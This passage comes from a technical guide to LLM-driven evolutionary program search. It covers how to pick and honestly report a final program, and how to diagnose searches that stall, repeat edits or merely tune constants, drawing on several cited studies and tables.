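| 4 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Knowing each finalist's true score would give a gain of 0.77. Scoring each finalist nine times achieves 83% of that gain and adds 9% to the number of evaluations in a search of 1,000 programs. Scoring each four times achieves 71% and adds 4%. If the error comes from the choice of test cases instead of variation between runs, repeating the same cases doesn't help, and the selection set has to be four or nine times as large to achieve the same gains.

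The finalists should come from different parts of the search. Near-copies of one program share the same weaknesses, so choosing among them gains little and doesn't protect against overfitting in their common ancestor. The starting program should also be included, to show whether the search improved anything on new data. When several finalists are within one standard error of the best, the simplest or fastest is a sensible choice, since the data doesn't clearly distinguish them.

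### Reporting the result

The user should then score the chosen program on the report set once, together with the starting program and the strongest simpler method. A useful report also gives the number of programs tested and finalists, and the winner's score on each of the three sets. The drop from the first score to the third is a direct estimate of the generalization gap.

If the user ran the search several times, the report should include every run. Wang and Zeng's headline program, for example, came from the best of five very uneven runs. A user who plans to keep the best of five searches can compare the best program from each on the selection set and report the one that scores highest.

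After a disappointing result on the report set, users may be tempted to change the prompt, search again and test the new winner on the same data. Each time they do this, the report set becomes more of a selection set. If five such attempts produce equally good programs, the best of the five scores will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. The user then needs fresh data to get an unbiased figure, or should state how many attempts have been tested on the report set.

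## When a search stalls or only tunes constants

A search can produce little even when its evaluator is sound and the winning program's score is genuine. The best score stops rising, or rises only because the model adjusts the constants in one program. This happens partly because the model tends to write the same few programs, and partly because the search uses evaluations on repeats and failures.

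### Why programs grow alike

*Mutation Without Variation* measured this tendency without scoring the programs. A language model repeatedly changed a program over 300 steps, and the researchers kept every valid change. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a small language built for the purpose. To count distinct structures, the researchers compared only the arrangement of loops, conditions and actions, ignoring details such as left or right.

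Across 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the median chain visited about 10 structures, while classical genetic programming visited about 143. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

A prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 structures on average, while one asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The choice of model mattered as much. Claude Sonnet 4 kept a single structure in some chains, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached up to 225. These numbers don't apply directly to a real search, where selection by score might break such loops and Python allows more variation than a toy language. But most chains produced few new structures after 50 to 100 steps, so a user can test a prompt and model with about 100 calls and without evaluating any programs.

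Showing the model its own earlier programs can make the problem worse. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, used the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on two specialized tasks, writing GPU code and writing learning-rate schedules for a program that lays out chips. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve scored below the same model answering without any history. Lu and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

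P(best | task, history)/P(best | task) = P(history | task, best)/P(history | task)

If the stored programs are half as likely to appear alongside the best algorithm as they are to appear in general, showing them halves the model's chance of writing that algorithm. By the same formula, a history of good programs helps. The harm is mainly a concern for small models on unfamiliar subjects, where the first programs are poor.

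Different searches stopping at the same score is another sign of the same tendency. On the 26-circle packing problem, *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports a best score of 2.541 for OpenEvolve with GPT-5, OpenEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro and ShinkaEvolve with GPT-5. The best known score is about 2.636. Because all three searches stopped at the same value, they probably found the same standard layout.

### What 121 searches changed

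Pelleriti and colleagues examined the searches whose winners they re-scored on private tests. Their records cover 44 runs of OpenEvolve, 30 of EvoX, 29 of GEPA and 18 of ShinkaEvolve. The runs used five language models and produced 10,672 programs in total. Six tasks were mathematical problems in Python and ten were programming contests in C++.

A language model then labeled each edit with one or more of nine types:

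| Edit type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Part of one routine, which keeps its role |
| Architectural change | A different approach replaces a core part |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones |
| Efficiency | The program gets the same output with less computation |
| Bug fix | An error, such as a missing check, disappears |
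| Pruning | The program loses a part |
| Refactor | Names or layout, with the same behavior |
| External dependency | The program starts or stops using a library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common label, but the types of edit most likely to raise the score were rarer. Compared with other edits, the odds of raising the score were 3.58 times as high for external dependencies (104 edits), 1.61 times as high for efficiency (464) and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes (1,075). If 20% of other edits raised the score, about 47% of external dependency edits and 28% of architectural changes would.

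The largest of these figures, the one for external dependencies, is the least reliable. A person labeled a sample of 200 edits without seeing the labeling model's answers, and the two agreed well except on that category. Timing may also inflate the ratios, since a search probably changes its approach more often early on, when any edit is more likely to help.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the searches spend most of their effort on the wrong types of edit. But tuning edits were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits, and 1.27 times as common in the winning programs' ancestry. Tuning is therefore productive as well as frequent. The more important question is whether a language model is the right tool for it.

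The winning programs were a median of six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. Almost any search tree would have paths about this short. If every new program took a random earlier program as its parent, the hundredth program would be about five steps from the start. The short paths are therefore weak evidence for Pelleriti and colleagues' interpretation that most of the budget went to dead branches.

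The best program appeared after about 75% of the iterations in mathematics and 49% in the contests. If the draws were independent and of equal quality, the best one would be equally likely to appear anywhere in the run, with a median of 50%. The mathematics searches were therefore building on earlier work until late in the run, but the contest figure is not evidence of this.

### Edits undone and redone

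In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added matched lines that earlier edits in the same ancestry had deleted. In one search, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted it and restored it again. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations.

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the 30% as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers. The share of exact copies is therefore lower. The share of repeated lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is automatic because the stock of deleted lines grows with every edit.

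How much of this repetition is just changed numbers depends on the set-up. In one contest, lines that repeated a deleted line with new numbers made up 44% of changed code with Gemini Flash and 20% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. The share fell to 2% when the DeepSeek model rewrote the whole file instead of making small edits, but this overstates the benefit because a rewrite changes many more lines. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, listing recently deleted lines and their scores in the prompt, but did not test it.

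### Evaluations that return nothing

Programs that crash or overrun the time limit can use a disproportionate share of the computing budget. Suppose a normal evaluation takes two minutes, the limit is ten, and one candidate in five overruns. The average evaluation then takes 3.6 minutes, and the overrunning candidates use 56% of the computing time. A short trial run on a few test cases would catch many of them, and lowering the limit to four minutes would cut their share to a third.

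GEPA's small-sample test rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs in these records. This saves evaluations if the sample is reliable, but with a noisy sample a search can reject nearly everything and stall, as GEPA did on the network-traffic task described earlier.

### Whether a breakthrough repeats

A search may also stall after a lucky step that the model can't easily repeat. For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues sent the saved prompt to a model ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, though very few had the same text as the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's.

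Pelleriti and colleagues go too far in calling the gain broadly reproducible, because the comparison leaves out the parent's score. On circle packing, 76% of the record is about 2.0, less than the 2.44 that AdaEvolve reached in its first iteration. In one of Pelleriti and colleagues' examples, the new programs scored 96% of the record because they had fallen back to the parent's level.

Wang and Zeng re-ran three steps from the ancestry of their best gravitational-wave program, 100 times each, and counted how often the result beat an earlier program.

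| Step | Mean score of re-runs | Share beating an earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| Program 47 to 69 | 1,035 | 89% |
| Program 140 to 151 | 1,647 | 53% |
| Program 485 to 486 | 3,275 | 71% beat program 204, 25% beat program 485 |

The unrounded percentages match 83 of 93, 47 of 89 and 65 of 92, so between 7 and 11 re-runs of each step probably produced no valid program. In the last step, only a quarter of the re-runs beat the immediate parent, which is the comparison that matters. The re-runs of that step scored on average 62% of the original program's 5,241. Wang and Zeng conclude that the breakthroughs came from a systematic process, not luck. Their evidence supports this for improvement over much older programs, but the record itself was unusually lucky.

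Both studies suggest repeating a prompt that has just produced a record. If each call has a 25% chance of beating the parent, ten more calls give a 94% chance of at least one more program that beats the parent, though it may not beat the new record.

### Tuning one program as a ceiling

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of a search's gain an ordinary optimizer could achieve. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs. For each program, one call to a language model picked up to eight constants to tune and a range for each, and a script moved the constants to the top of the file. The median program had six constants. Bayesian optimization then tried 24 settings, starting with eight random ones and choosing the rest using a statistical model fitted to the scores so far.

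Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. A user can avoid ending up with a worse program by keeping the original settings as one of the options. For 15 programs, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned score with the final best score of the run that produced the program, and tuning matched or beat the run in 13 cases. On the Heilbronn problem, one run ended at 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

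This took one model call and 24 evaluations. A typical full run made 134 model calls and used about 1.7 million input and 0.5 million output tokens. On these mathematics tasks, an optimizer could therefore have done much of the late work for less money, but not the early work, because the search had to write the program before anything could tune it.

Pelleriti and colleagues call the tuned score a ceiling and attribute the final score minus this ceiling to new structure. With only 24 trials to tune about six constants, the true ceiling is probably higher, so the method tends to overstate the contribution of new structure. Two programs with the same idea can also have different ceilings if they expose different numbers of constants.

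Late gains look similar in *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It ran a search on the language-model training contest that Jin and colleagues used, starting from code whose training time people had already cut from about 2,700 seconds to 142.8. The search saved another 2.6 seconds, 0.9 of them from better data loading and the rest from new starting weights, settings and schedules.

A tuning pass suits tasks with a fast, repeatable score and a fixed problem. When each evaluation takes 10 to 20 minutes, as in the gravitational-wave search, 24 sequential trials take four to eight hours. If programs must work on new data, tuning can overfit the search data, so both the tuned and untuned versions belong among the finalists compared on the selection set. A new kind of program is also worth tuning before it is discarded, because badly chosen constants can make a good idea score poorly.

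### Separate subpopulations and diversity rules

Islands keep one successful program from taking over the search. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), each island specializes in one family of data transformations. In the ablation tests, merging the islands into one pool hurt results most, because the programs converged on a few dominant patterns.

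There is no safe default for the number of islands. In AdaEvolve's tests, with three runs per version, two fixed islands beat five on circle packing, 2.619 to 2.589, but five beat two on a signal-processing task, 0.609 to 0.551. Having more islands also leaves fewer programs on each. Yan and colleagues compared one and two islands over ten runs on recovering an equation of motion from data, using the base-10 logarithm of the error as the score, so lower is better.

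| System | Best run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

The second island improved the mean by 0.24, while individual runs differed by about 3.5, so this gain could be chance.

Sorting programs into a grid preserves variety within an island. *RankEvolve* (2026) assigns programs to cells by length and by how much their text differs from the rest, and keeps only the best program in each cell. A short, unusual program with a mediocre score can survive because it competes only with others in its cell. However, differences in text are an imperfect guide to differences in behavior.

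Other rules remove copies. ShinkaEvolve's similarity check, described earlier, clearly improved its circle-packing results, while an extra check by a language model added little. Lu and colleagues compare syntax trees, which ignore comments and spacing, and keep a near-copy only if it beats the stored program by a set margin. If the evaluator is noisy, that margin should exceed the noise, or copies that score higher by chance will be kept.

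Variety alone is a poor target for a search. Zou and colleagues found no significant link between the number of distinct solution groups in a run and its final score. Runs did better when they improved early and moved far from the starting program in a consistent direction. OpenEvolve had the most varied programs of the six agents they studied but stayed closest to the starting program. These are correlations, so they don't show whether forcing a search to move farther would help.

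### Restarting and backtracking

The restarts that Xu and colleagues tested, described earlier, changed the type of algorithm without a clear gain in score. Yan and colleagues return to an earlier state only when progress fades. They measure each improvement as the share of the remaining distance to a target score that it closes, and keep a running average:

m ← β·m + (1 − β)·R

R is the share of the distance to the target score that the latest program closed, or 0 if it brought no improvement. Suppose β is 0.9, m starts at 0, and a program closes 20% of the distance, so m becomes 0.02. If the threshold is 0.005, m falls below it after 14 programs without progress. The search then returns to an earlier point in its history, favoring the earliest, and removes everything later from the prompt. The rule needs a target score, which many open problems lack.

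Over ten runs, this backtracking eliminated the worst results and made the best ones slightly worse. That is a good tradeoff for a user who can run the search only once. It helps less when a user runs many searches and keeps the best result, since bad runs can be discarded.

### Wider exploration when progress stops

AdaEvolve adjusts its exploration continuously. It keeps a running average G of squared relative improvements, and on each iteration explores with probability

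0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √G)

Exploring means drawing a parent at random and asking for something different. The idea is sensible, but the published formula barely reacts to progress. If every program improved the record by 10%, G would be 0.01 and the probability of exploring would fall only from 0.70 to 0.65. The published thresholds would also treat steady gains of 10% as a stall, because the search adds an island when G is at most 0.02 everywhere and asks for new tactics when G is at most 0.12. Either the code scales G differently or the system explores and asks for tactics almost all the time.

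Removing the adjustable exploration lowered the circle-packing score from 2.629 to 2.591. On signal processing, the score fell from 0.718 to 0.681, but the same system and model averaged 0.698 in the main results, and the drop from that average is no larger than the variation between runs. Zou and colleagues' adaptive agent also broadens its search after a stall, and its lead was small too.

### Ideas from outside the search

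The strongest evidence is for giving the model new ideas. When AdaEvolve stalls, a separate model call reads the task, the evaluator and recent failures and proposes a different method. Removing this step lowered the circle-packing score to 2.521 and the signal-processing score to 0.548, the largest drop in each test. In one circle-packing run, the score had been stuck at 2.541 for eight iterations. The call suggested placing the circles with SLSQP, a standard optimizer for problems with constraints, and the next program reached 2.610.

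*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a similar system that asks for guidance after several periods in a row with too little improvement. Each request lists earlier suggestions and their results, so the model doesn't repeat a failed one. In a 50-iteration run with two stalls, three requests produced nine suggestions, one of which led to a new best score.

Human knowledge may help more than either, since expert advice in the prompts doubled the average score of Wang and Zeng's search, though its runs varied widely. A model's own suggestions can't supply facts it doesn't know, which is the situation Lu and colleagues describe. A user whose search has stalled should therefore add a page of expert notes or a few published methods to the prompt before running a longer search.

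### What to log during a run

A search can go a long time without a new record and still not have stalled. If programs were independent draws of equal quality, the chance of no new record between program k and program m would be k/m. After a record at program 100, a gap of at least 50 programs would occur two times in three, and a gap of at least 900 one time in ten. The signs below help distinguish a stall from an ordinary gap. No study has established general thresholds for them, so changes within a run matter more than absolute values.

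| Sign | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates return a valid score | Programs have become fragile or slow | Short trial runs, smaller edits, one or two repairs |
| Overrunning programs use a large share of the time | The time limit is too generous | A lower limit |
| New programs match stored ones once comments and names are ignored | The model is repeating itself | New prompt wording, another model, a similarity check |
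| Most likely parents come from one ancestor | One family has taken over | Islands, a limit on each family |
| Many added lines were deleted earlier | Edits are going in circles | Show recent deletions and their scores |
| Recent records changed only numbers | The structure has settled | Tune the constants with an optimizer |
| Tuning an earlier program matches the current best | Later iterations added little structure | Tune, then ask for a different method |
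| Repeating the record's prompt never beats the parent | The last step was a rare draw | Extend other programs too |
| Separate runs stop at the same score | They have found the same standard solution | Expert notes, published methods |
| Programs stay close to the starting code | The starting program limits the search | A fresh draft or a different starting program |
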